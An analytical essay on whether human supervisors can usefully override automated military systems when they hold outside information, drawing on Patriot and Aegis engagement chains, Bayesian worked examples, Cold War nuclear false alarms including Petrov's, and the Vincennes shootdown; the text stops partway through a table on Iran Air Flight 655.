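# Can a human supervisor usefully override a long automated computation in war when the machine lacks information the human has?

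## What a person can add to a computation too long to check

Some military systems turn sensor data into a shot, an alarm or a list of targets with almost no human work in between. Most of the early examples were in air defence. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, names the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, two guns that shoot at incoming missiles, as early weapons in which a sensor reading could trigger fire. Networks that warn of missile launches and newer software that picks out targets from surveillance data also work this way.

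These systems all run a long automated computation, a chain of machine steps from sensor data to the final result that is too long or too fast for a supervisor to recheck. Armed forces usually still keep a person at the end of the chain who can stop it. That person's purpose is not obvious, since someone who cannot check the work seems badly placed to correct it. One common answer is that people receive information the machine does not, such as a radio call from another unit or a telephone call from air traffic control.

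A human is in the loop when the system acts only after a person approves the action, on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and out of the loop when nobody can watch the system and step in before it finishes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls these arrangements semi-autonomous, supervised autonomous and fully autonomous operation. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) credits a typology of this kind to Human Rights Watch.

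The same device can move between these arrangements. Scharre gives the example of a household thermostat, which runs out of the loop while its owner is away, but on the loop if the owner can watch and change it from a phone. Weapons also move between them when a crew switches modes. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can switch to firing without waiting for approval.

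The phrases are ambiguous, though, because people draw "the loop" in different places. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a British training card produced with the defence laboratory Dstl, uses the AMRAAM air-to-air missile as its example. A pilot finds an aircraft on radar, decides by various means that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers to it. Whether the pilot counts as in the loop depends on whether the loop is drawn around the launch or around the missile's final search.

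We also can't tell what a person knows from their place in the loop. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, describe a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy beyond visual range and relies entirely on sensors and computer processors to decide. They count this as meaningful human control, a term from United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and for purposes of legal responsibility they may well be right. But the pilot has no other information to check the machines' conclusion against, and so can add only consent. Judging a real incident therefore requires knowing what the machine computed, who decided, what outside information existed and whether it reached that person.

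### From radar echo to shot

The American Patriot, a truck-borne missile battery that shoots at aircraft and missiles, shows where a supervisor can and cannot intervene in an automated engagement. According to AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, the radar handles detection, identification, classification, tracking and missile guidance. A crew of three operates the battery from a shelter on the back of a truck. In simplified form, an engagement runs as follows, and most air-defence systems work similarly.

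1. Detect. The radar sends out pulses, and software separates the echoes of flying objects from those of the ground, the sea and the weather.
2. Track. Software joins successive echoes into a track, the record the system keeps of one detected object, with its position, speed, height and assigned identity. If the records of two aircraft get swapped here, the error runs on into every later step.
3. Classify. Software compares the track with stored profiles. Speed, height, angle of climb or dive and position relative to known air corridors all help to separate an airliner from a bomber or a missile.
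4. Query by IFF. The letters stand for identification friend or foe, a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend. Silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because transponders break, crews load the wrong codes, and an airliner does not carry the military ones. The track now gets an identity such as friend, unknown or hostile.
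5. Assign a weapon. Software ranks the hostile tracks by the threat they pose, picks a launcher and works out where the missile should meet its target.
6. Fire. The missile leaves the launcher, either at once or after a person presses a button.

The supervisor can do almost nothing about detection or tracking, where the calculations are continuous and mostly invisible. The first chance to intervene is at identification, which the crew can do by hand in Patriot's manual identification mode. Intervention remains possible until launch. The U.S. Army's 1997 field manual *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes software that determines which targets are hostile and in what order to engage them, then shows the operators the result. Depending on the mode, the system fires by itself or waits for a command. According to the manual, the operator can override any automatic engagement decision.

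The crew can change a label or withhold a shot, but neither power lets them check whether the label is correct. If the tracking software has confused two aircraft, the screen shows one hostile track with a speed and a height, just as it would if the software had made no mistake. An operator can't detect the mistake from the screen, however long and carefully they study it.

### One fact against a long calculation

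A supervisor who cannot check a long computation may still know something that shows its result is wrong. Suppose the screen shows a hostile track, and air traffic control calls to report that a scheduled flight, which took off nine minutes ago, is now at that very spot. The supervisor can reject the hostile label without knowing which step went wrong. Similarly, a mathematician can reject a two-hundred-page proof by finding a single counterexample to the theorem, without knowing which line contains the error.

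An outside cue is information that bears on the decision and reaches the person but is not among the machine's inputs. A person overrides a machine when they stop, reverse or disregard what it is doing or recommending. An override is correct if the machine was wrong, wrong if the machine was right, and missed if the person fails to overrule a machine that was wrong.

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgment with simple formulas on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the book's best-known example. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the estimate to nearly zero,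 however good the table is on other Fridays.

Meehl is an odd source for this argument because he distrusted unaided judgment. In his book, he found that formulas did as well as clinicians or better, and later studies supported this. Recht summarises a 2000 meta-analysis of 136 predictions by Grove and colleagues. Mechanical methods did better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and clinicians did substantially better in fewer than 6%. In a 2006 review of 48 predictions by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, the results favoured the statistical method in 52% and the clinician in 10%.

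Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula better combines the same data. Recht shows why the formula should win that comparison. If we group people by their recorded features and score each forecaster on the average, the best possible forecast for everyone in a group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, and a formula is a way to compute that forecast. The proof does not cover information that nobody recorded, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. In air defence, Meehl's evidence is a reason for a supervisor not to second-guess the classification from the same radar picture, but his example allows for an override when the supervisor knows something the radar picture does not show.

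People still make most high-stakes predictions seventy years after Meehl. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) suggests one possible explanation, which is that people often have information nobody encoded for the algorithm, and uses emergency room triage as its example. *The Value of Context* (2024) adds that an algorithm may take in far more inputs than a doctor can, but its designer chose them beforehand. A patient with an unusual history can tell the doctor about it but cannot add it to the algorithm's inputs. Similarly, an airliner's crew can explain themselves to a person over the radio, but can communicate with a tracking algorithm only through the signals its designers provided for.

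The professor's leg is an easy case, however, because the evidence is close to conclusive and nobody has a motive to fake it. In war, a report may be vague, out of date or about a different aircraft, and the enemy gains if the crew believes a false one.

### The human as fail-safe

Scharre (2015), in *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, wrote that machines often outperform people at narrow tasks but are "brittle". Outside the conditions their programmers planned for, they fail, often badly, whereas a person would adapt. His 2016 paper built on this by describing three roles that people can play in weapon systems. The weapon does not work without the essential operator. The moral agent judges whether the target is worth the harm. The fail-safe steps in when the weapon starts to fail or when circumstances change and the attack is no longer appropriate. Scharre expected automation to take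 over the operator's role fairly easily and the other two with much more difficulty.

He illustrated all three with an episode from the air war over Kosovo, taken from Pietrucha (2015), *Why the Next Fighter Will Be Manned, and the One After That*. On 17 April 1999 two American F-15E fighters set out to destroy a mobile early-warning radar in Serbia. One launched an AGM-130, a bomb that a weapons officer in the aircraft steers by remote control, using an infrared camera in the bomb's nose. The crew aimed it at coordinates from the Air Operations Center, the headquarters that ran the campaign, and still had not found the radar in the camera's picture while the bomb was in flight.

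Twelve seconds before impact, the image sharpened. The crew saw what looked like a tower, then decided it was a church. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the bomb and steered it into an empty field several hundred metres away. Pietrucha and other airmen reviewed the tape afterwards. They found nothing that was clearly a radar, but the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church was unmistakable.

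This episode needs care as evidence about supervisors, because the machine had computed very little. Headquarters supplied the coordinates, a man flew the bomb by hand, and the information that saved the church came through the weapon's own camera. It was outside information only in the sense that the coordinates didn't account for it and the bomb had no software that could have used it. The episode supports the idea that late information can invalidate a plan that nobody in the cockpit could recheck, and that nine seconds were enough for a crew already flying the weapon and watching the picture. Someone who had watched an automatic system run uneventfully for six hours might need those nine seconds just to notice the problem.

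Pietrucha, an Air Force colonel with 156 combat missions, was arguing against pilotless fighters, so he naturally chose cases that favour aircrew. He reports that two weeks later his own flight of four also found a church in its sights and ditched its weapons, and that another flight in the same strike found a car and a busload of nuns and brought its bombs home. He gives no count of bombs that crews steered away from genuine radars, and such a count may not exist.

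Scharre's fail-safe can also limit damage without a telephone call. He accepts that a person in or on the loop may learn of a failure only after the first wrong shot, perhaps just by seeing its result. Even then, the person can prevent the next one, whereas an unsupervised weapon could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. How much damage the person prevents depends on how quickly the weapon fires and how quickly the person notices the failure.

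### How strong a cue has to be

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much a cue should count. It is simplest to use with odds. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95% of the tracks that software labels hostile really are hostile. The odds that a track with this label is hostile are then 19 to 1. A supervisor can update those odds after a new report by dividing them by how many times more likely the report would be if the aircraft were civil than if it were hostile.

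Suppose air traffic control telephones to say that a particular civil flight is at the aircraft's position. Such calls come for half of all civil aircraft that stray into the battery's view and, because controllers sometimes mix up two aircraft, for 1% of hostile ones. The call is therefore 50 times as likely if the aircraft is civil. It reduces the odds that the aircraft is hostile from 19 to 1 to 0.38 to 1 (19 ÷ 50), which lowers the probability from the 95% calculated by the radar and its software to about 28%.

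A vague report should change the estimate less. If another unit mentions that there may be some civil traffic about, and people make that remark in 60% of civil cases and 20% of hostile ones, the remark is only 3 times as likely when the aircraft is civil. The odds fall to 6.3 to 1, and the aircraft is still 86% likely to be hostile. The speaker's rank and tone of voice matter only if they change how often such a report would come in either case. Deception can weaken even a specific report. If hostile pilots learn to pass for the scheduled flight, so that the controller's specific call comes for 10% of them instead of 1%, that call is only 5 times as likely when the aircraft is civil, and the aircraft is still 79% likely to be hostile.

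That last phrase is loose: the chance that the aircraft is hostile is 79%, down from 95%. Whether 79% or 86% is enough to fire on is a further matter, and it depends on what the mistakes cost. Call the cost of a wrong shot, at an aircraft that was civil, *S*. Call the cost of a wrong hold, which lets a hostile aircraft through, *H*. Ignore the price of the missile and count right decisions as free. If *p* is the probability that the aircraft is hostile, the expected cost of firing is (1 − *p*) × *S* and the expected cost of holding is *p* × *H*. Firing is the better choice when

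(1 − *p*) × *S* < *p* × *H*, or equivalently *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *S* ÷ *H*.

The rule is to fire when the probability that the target is hostile exceeds *S* ÷ (*S* + *H*), where *S* is the harm from a wrong shot and *H* is the harm from a wrong hold. This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, and about 91% if a wrong shot is ten times as bad as a wrong hold.

| What the supervisor has heard | Odds hostile | Probability hostile | Fire only if a wrong shot costs less than |
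|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the machine's output | 19 to 1 | 95% | 19 times a wrong hold |
| A vague report (3 times likelier if civil) | 6.3 to 1 | 86% | 6.3 times a wrong hold |
| A specific report (50 times likelier if civil) | 0.38 to 1 | 28% | 0.38 times a wrong hold |

Weak cues can therefore matter a lot. If wrongly firing is ten times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the machine's output alone justifies firing, but the vague remark is enough to justify holding, even though the aircraft is still very probably hostile. If the two errors are equally bad, the same remark should not change the decision. Two officers who agree on every fact about the aircraft could reasonably act differently, because the harm of wrongly holding fire depends on whether the aircraft is alone near a civil airway in a quiet week or in the middle of a missile raid.

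All this holds only for information the machine has not already used. Suppose the software puts the odds that an aircraft is hostile at 19 to 1, partly because the aircraft gave no IFF reply. The operator sees this silence on the screen and thinks it is four times likelier from an enemy. The odds should stay at 19 to 1 because the software has already taken the silence into account. Once the machine's data include the silence, it is certain whether the aircraft is hostile or civil, so the ratio is 1. Multiplying by four would count the silence twice and wrongly raise the odds to 76 to 1, or nearly 99%. Counting evidence of a civil aircraft twice would wrongly lower them. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), a review of how people adjust computer forecasts, includes absence from the model in its definition of a broken-leg cue and calls a correction for something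 already in the model double counting.

Double counting is hard to avoid. If two ships share a data link, the second may report a track as hostile only because the first sent it that label, yet the report sounds like independent confirmation. A similar problem arises with the C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases. Its operator must approve each target, and its software already draws a no-fire sector around friendly aircraft. One operator quoted by Scharre described the job as a final check that the target really is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. That check adds very little if the operator relies on the same information the software used to draw the sector, but it could add a lot if the operator has just heard that a helicopter is taking off.

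### Scoring overrides as a policy

One case in which a supervisor correctly overrode a machine cannot settle whether supervisors help, because it leaves out the cases in which someone stopped a machine that was right. Meehl, who saw this problem from the start, allowed that clinicians might be unusually good at noticing exceptions such as a broken leg, but insisted on checking those exceptions in the same way as the formula's predictions, on average over many cases. Recht is wary of this because, he argues, the statistical rule wins almost by definition once everyone agrees to judge by averages. Yet it is hard to see how else to judge a standing rule about overrides for a weapon that will face thousands of tracks, provided that the average weights each kind of mistake by the harm it does.

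Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a machine makes 1,000 recommendations to fire, of which 980 are right and 20 are wrong. An operator listens to the radio, watches the screen and overrules the machine when something seems wrong. The operator stops 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations, an excellent record, but also stops 49 of the 980 right ones, or 5%.

| | Operator stops the shot | Operator lets it go |
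|---|---|---|
| Machine wrong (20) | 15 correct overrides | 5 missed overrides |
| Machine right (980) | 49 wrong overrides | 931 correct shots |

The operator raises the total number of mistakes from 20 to 54, and more than three-quarters of the targets that the operator spared were hostile. The operator prevents 15 wrong shots but adds 49 wrong holds. If *S* is the harm from a wrong shot and *H* the harm from a wrong hold, overriding does more good than harm only if 15 × *S* is more than 49 × *H*, which means a wrong shot must be more than about 3.3 times as harmful as a wrong hold. Many people would set the ratio far higher than that when the wrong shot destroys a full airliner, though a crew whose own base lies under the incoming missile might not.

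The break-even figure depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong. If engineers cut its errors from 20 in 1,000 recommendations to 2 and the operator's habits stay the same, the operator prevents one or two wrong shots and still causes about 50 wrong holds. A wrong shot then has to be about 33 times as bad as a wrong hold for the overrides to do more good than harm. If 200 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong, as might happen in crowded or unfamiliar airspace, the same operator prevents 150 wrong shots and causes 40 wrong holds. Overriding is then worthwhile even if a wrong shot is only about a quarter as bad as a wrong hold. If Scharre is right that machines are brittle and fail in bunches when conditions leave their design range, a supervisor may do more harm than good in routine operations and be very valuable when those failures occur.

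Scharre himself noticed that intuition handles this sort of tally badly. In his 2015 article, he wrote of self-driving cars that people dwell on the few cases in which a human would have done better, even where automation would save thousands of lives overall. With weapons, too, people will remember an airliner saved by a telephone call more readily than 49 hostile aircraft that got away one at a time.

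### Four conditions for a useful override

A cue that would have changed everything is no help if it is in the wrong building. For outside information to produce a correct override, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The cue reaches the person.
2. It arrives in time.
3. The person believes it over the machine, and is right to.
4. The person has the authority and the means to act on it.

The information a person can add has to reach them first, which depends on telephone lines, radio frequencies and whoever is on the other end. In the worked example, suppose air traffic control calls about half of all civil aircraft and almost no hostile ones. Then the absence of a call is mild evidence that the aircraft is hostile, and should raise the probability from 95% to about 97%. If the line is down, the absence of a call is not evidence either way. An operator who does not know that the line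 is down will still treat it as evidence and become more confident about firing.

Scharre explains why a supervisor on the loop, who can intervene in principle, may have too little time to do so. There is a delay between the start of a failure and its correction, partly because communications are slow and partly because a person needs time to realize that something is wrong and choose a remedy. In his example, a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive passenger only the illusion of control in dense traffic at highway speed, but it may add real safety in a slow car with an attentive driver. A clear outside cue about what is wrong can help the supervisor understand the failure sooner, but it doesn't give them more time before a missile arrives.

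Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or the absence of one, despite available evidence against it. It leads supervisors to miss overrides they should make, while too much faith in a rumour leads them to make wrong ones. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* reviews laboratory work on a mild version of this problem in business forecasting. In a 1998 experiment, business students forecast a series of numbers using rumours about where it would go next. They made good use of correct rumours and soon spotted false ones, but after a false rumour they discounted the true one that followed, at least for a while. In other studies, people used extra information less well than they could have and did not learn to give it more weight. A battery crew that has had two false reports in a shift might treat a third, accurate one the same way, though a student forecasting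 exercise is weak evidence about crews in combat.

A supervisor needs both the authority and the means to override a weapon, and may have one without the other. An operator may have a working button and standing orders not to touch it, or full permission and a menu too confusing to use in ten seconds. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute, examines the screens and controls that let operators monitor a system and, if necessary, deactivate or override it. In her account, these work only if the design lets people do what they are trying to do and if they have trained on it, and both get harder as weapons become more complex. The supervised weapons Scharre described were on crewed ships, bases and vehicles, where somebody could physically disable them as a last resort. A remote supervisor has to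 rely on software and a communications link, and the weapon's designers have decided in advance whether it stops or keeps firing when the link drops.

An override needs all four conditions at once, so small chances of failure in each combine into a much larger chance of missing an error. Suppose a cue exists for every machine error and the conditions hold or fail independently. If each holds nine times in ten, the supervisor catches about two-thirds of the errors. For the supervisor to catch 15 in 20, as the operator in the tally did, each condition would have to hold about 93% of the time. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic for a battery under attack, where the radio is crowded, time is short and the crew has the most reason to trust the screen.

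## False warnings of nuclear attack, 1979 to 1983

The most cited examples of people rightly disbelieving a military computer come from nuclear warning centres late in the Cold War. In these cases, computers turned sensor data into a report that missiles were on the way, and officers decided whether to believe it. A nuclear launch needed human approval, although some lesser measures followed an alarm almost automatically.

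*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by Senators Hart and Goldwater, describes how the American system detected a launch. Satellites scanned for the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor and compared it with the signatures of earlier Soviet launches. If a launch was real, ground radars should have detected the missile itself minutes later. The two methods depend on different physics, so a natural heat source that causes a false alarm from a satellite is unlikely to cause one from a radar as well.

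Computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, combined data from satellites and radars and sent the results to other command posts. These included the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites, and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, also sent data directly to those posts. An officer at SAC could therefore receive two reports of a submarine attack, one directly from the sensors and one through NORAD.

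If something looked threatening, duty officers held a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president.

### A simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a software simulation of a Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. According to Smith's *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, testers had meant to run the scenario on an off-line backup but ran it on the operational system. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force chief of staff after four months of investigation that tests could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3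 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memorandum in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the warning was false and began alert procedures. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches.

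Brown wrote that officers conclusively judged the warning false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says NORAD assessed that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data appeared. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, the latter without the president aboard. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved. Brown credited a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

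Two hundred missiles in flight would almost certainly have shown up on some of the sensors, so the lack of any detection was very strong evidence against a real attack. But that evidence came from other machines. The officers contributed by comparing a processed display with the data it should have been based on.

They made that comparison quickly, but perhaps not quickly enough for a president deciding whether to retaliate. Robert Gates, a former White House aide whose memoir the National Security Archive quotes, put the president's time to order retaliation at three to seven minutes. In November, reaching a firm answer took about that long. William Odom, a military assistant in the White House, argued in *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, a memorandum of June 1980, for forces and communications that could survive an attack, so that a president would not have to respond in the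 "five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

### A faulty chip

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where officers said they had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles from submarines.

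Hart and Goldwater found from interviews with Air Force personnel that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the displayed launches did not fit any pattern expected of an attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. Ending the alert took longer, and the threat assessment conference closed thirty-two minutes after SAC's first false display. The Pentagon's duty officer had called the conference largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but it set off routine precautions of its own. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way.

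The fault was in a chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To check its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. The computers that analysed the sensor data were working properly, but NORAD's staff had no display of the outgoing messages. On 6 June engineers ran the same configuration to find the fault, and it recurred. SAC crews started their engines again, but according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers dealt with it without a threat assessment conference.

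SAC's telephone call was close to the kind of outside cue that defenders of human supervision have in mind. The people who answered were looking at the data before the faulty chip corrupted them. The government then made such checks routine. A fact sheet circulated by Carter's national security adviser, Brzezinski (1980), describes a special secure telephone connection between the three centres that let officers override false computer indications. SAC also told its duty officer to compare the direct data with NORAD's, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

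### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet Air Defence Forces, was on duty at a command centre near Moscow. Satellites monitored the American missile fields for the heat of a launch, and a computer at the centre analysed their readings. The computer reported one missile, then four more.

According to doc.surf's *1983 Soviet nuclear false alarm incident*, the false alarm was caused by a rare alignment of sunlight on high clouds with the satellites' Molniya orbits, long ellipses that keep a satellite over the far north for hours. The computer classified the reflected sunlight as rocket exhaust. Engineers later corrected the error by checking the readings against a satellite in a different kind of orbit.

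Petrov had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command, RFE/RL reports, but he treated it as a false alarm. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* lists the reasons he later gave. He expected a real American strike to be a barrage rather than five missiles. He doubted the satellite technology, which was new, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual.

Petrov did not claim to have been certain. He described "a funny feeling in my gut" and said that he did not want to make a mistake and simply made a decision. He also recalled fifteen seconds of shock, according to Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). In *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018), Kania presents the episode as a lesson in the value of human judgment, but she too calls the decision a guess.

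Petrov's reasons varied in strength, and only the radar's failure to detect missiles could count as new evidence. The computer reported five missiles, and Petrov had believed since before his shift that a first strike would be enormous. The machine lacked this information, so the example fits the argument for human supervision, but Petrov's inference depended on the Americans attacking in the way Soviet officers expected. Judging by size alone would also have led NORAD staff to believe the false alarm of November 1979. According to the National Security Archive, their screens showed 1,400 missiles, which matched what a first strike was expected to look like.

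The system was new, which was a reason to give any of its alarms less weight, but not a way to tell whether this one was real.

Soviet ground radars could not see missiles beyond the horizon, so for the first few minutes they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack had begun. The lack of radar detections became evidence against an attack only once real missiles should have come into view. Petrov's initial judgment must therefore have relied mostly on the small number of missiles reported and his distrust of the satellites, with the radars supporting it later.

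American officers reasoned similarly in less famous cases. On 3 October 1979 one of three radars on the West Coast reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, says the Pentagon duty officer should technically have opened a call to the defence secretary and other senior officials. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted impact time was passing. The radar had detected a piece of a rocket falling out of orbit.

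An officer who knew the order in which the sensors should respond could doubt the alarm of June 1978 without any new message, because it came from a radar that should have been among the last to see an attack. Odom (1978) noted in *Daily Report Item* that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning. NORAD found a computer mistake within seven minutes.

Historians disagree about how close the false alarm came to causing a launch. According to RFE/RL, the chain of command would have approved a counterstrike if Petrov had passed the warning on, and Kania writes that an officer who trusted the system might have brought about a world war. But Petrov was not the only person who could have prevented a launch. According to Daily Kos, an automated alert had already gone to the general staff by the time the screen showed five missiles. His superiors could also have waited for radar confirmation,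 which they had the same reasons to want as he did. Petrov was right to disbelieve the warning, but whether he prevented a war depends on what others would have done.

### Why a run of false alarms proves little

All of these alarms were false, so someone who disbelieved every warning would have been right every time. On this record, that person would have done better than the actual officers, who sent up ten fighters and twice had bomber crews start their engines. Those precautions carried some risk. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and reporters later asked whether Soviet duty officers might see an American alert on their screens and respond with a Soviet alert.

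Hart and Goldwater counted 147 missile display conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. There were also four threat assessment conferences in that period, but there had never been a missile attack conference, the highest level. If we treat the 147 cases as independent, this is good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that officers would escalate less than about 2% of false alarms to the highest level. At nearly 100 such conferences a year, a 2% rate would still mean about two mistaken escalations annually. The record contains no information about the opposite error, dismissing a real attack. The senators raised part of this problem when they asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

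Showing that officers can tell true alarms from false ones requires testing them on both. In an exercise, crews could face simulated attacks and simulated faults without knowing which is which. Even ten simulated attacks would expose a crew that dismisses every alarm, because it would miss all ten. The simulation would have to include the raw sensor displays, or the crew could pass by noticing, as in 1979, that they were blank. It would also have to surprise the crew, which is difficult because Brown banned connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned after the November alarm. The ban was sensible, but it moved realistic tests to separate equipment, where the crew may well guess that the attack is an exercise.

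Without such tests, the officers' reasons are the next best evidence. Officers at NORAD and SAC dismissed the alarms because working sensors showed no missiles. By the same reasoning, they would have taken the alarms seriously if the sensors had shown missiles, so their reasoning could at least distinguish a false alarm from a real attack. Petrov's could too, since he expected a real attack to be a barrage, and hundreds of missiles would presumably have worried him more. A gut feeling is harder to trust because nobody can say what would have changed it.

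A low prior probability of attack, however, is itself context the machine lacked. A satellite computer checks for the signature of a launch and has no information about whether anyone has a reason to start a war. If a real attack came once in fifty years, and possible threats kept arriving at the rate of 1979 and 1980, only about one in 5,000 would be real. An officer who starts out sceptical is using this knowledge and deserves credit for it.

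An engineer could build a fixed scepticism into the machine by requiring more evidence before it raises an alarm. A person can add to this only by using current events to judge how likely an attack is, and events can mislead them. Petrov's alarm came weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Tension was high, and an officer who took account of the news would have had more reason than usual to believe the computer.

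Political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, thinks the American alarms could have ended worse if they had come during a serious dispute with Moscow or at the same time as Soviet missile tests. Nervous officials might then have launched the bombers or done something more dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds broken communications to these circumstances. A coincidence with Soviet tests was quite possible. On 15 March 1980, between the November and June alarms, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the projected path of one was unusual enough to trigger a threat assessment conference. If that had happened on 9 November, the sensors would have detected real missiles, and the officers would have had to notice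 that the sensors showed four while the screen showed hundreds.

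## The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

In the nuclear alarms of 1979 to 1983, computers reported attacks that were not happening, and officers recognized the reports as false. In the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, the error was human. Computers on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly tracked a climbing airliner, but some of the crew told their captain that a fighter was diving at them. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people aboard Iran Air Flight 655.

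Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American military investigation, and his report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, ran a separate inquiry. But according to the Islamic Republic of Iran's *Memorial* (1990), a pleading to the International Court of Justice, ICAO took much of its account from the censored version of Fogarty's report and could not check most of it. The two inquiries therefore overlap heavily as sources on events inside the ship. Iran denied that the Americans had misidentified the aircraft, but ICAO's governing council blamed "errors in identification", according to *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992).

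The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system that joins radar, computers and missile launchers. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in *Machine Failing* that Aegis could automate everything from tracking a target to firing at it. The public version of Fogarty's report leaves out the description of the ship's combat doctrine, so we can't tell from it which mode Aegis was in that morning. But a human was in the loop, and there was no automatic shot to veto. Captain Will Rogers III turned the firing key after a superior had agreed to the engagement, and a crew member pressed a button to authorise the launch.

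Aegis computed the aircraft's position, course, speed and height, and matched transponder replies to tracks, but the crew decided what kind of aircraft it was. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.

### Seven minutes

The Vincennes and a frigate, the USS Elmer Montgomery, had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the Airbus took off at 10:17 local time. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The Vincennes's radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, and an operator marked it "unknown, assumed enemy". At about 10:20 the identification supervisor announced a transponder code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Another sailor then tagged the track as an F-14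 on the large screens in front of the captain.

At 10:21 the ship's crew told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force, that they would engage the F-14 at 20 miles unless it turned away. Less agreed, but told them to warn the aircraft first. Around the same time, a man who had watched the track slowly rise called out "possible COMAIR" (a commercial airliner). Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

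The aircraft came within 20 miles of the ship at 10:22, but Rogers held fire because his ship had detected no fighter radar. One of his two main guns had jammed, and an officer was turning the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats, which sent books and loose equipment falling off the desks. Shortly before 10:24, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air reports to the command team, began calling out that the aircraft was descending. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds later. The missiles hit eight miles from the ship as the Airbus climbed through 13,500 feet.

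Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to engage it. Rogers spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats.

### What Aegis recorded and what the captain heard

| | Aegis recorded | The crew reported | People elsewhere knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | A steady climb, to 12,950 feet at launch | A descent; 7,800 feet in the ship's report that day | The pilots had told controllers they were climbing to 14,000 feet |
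| Transponder | Code 6760 on a channel airliners use, and no military code | Military code 1100, which the crew linked to F-14s | The Bandar Abbas tower had assigned code 6760 |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | Increasing; 445 knots in the ship's report that day | Airbuses normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots |
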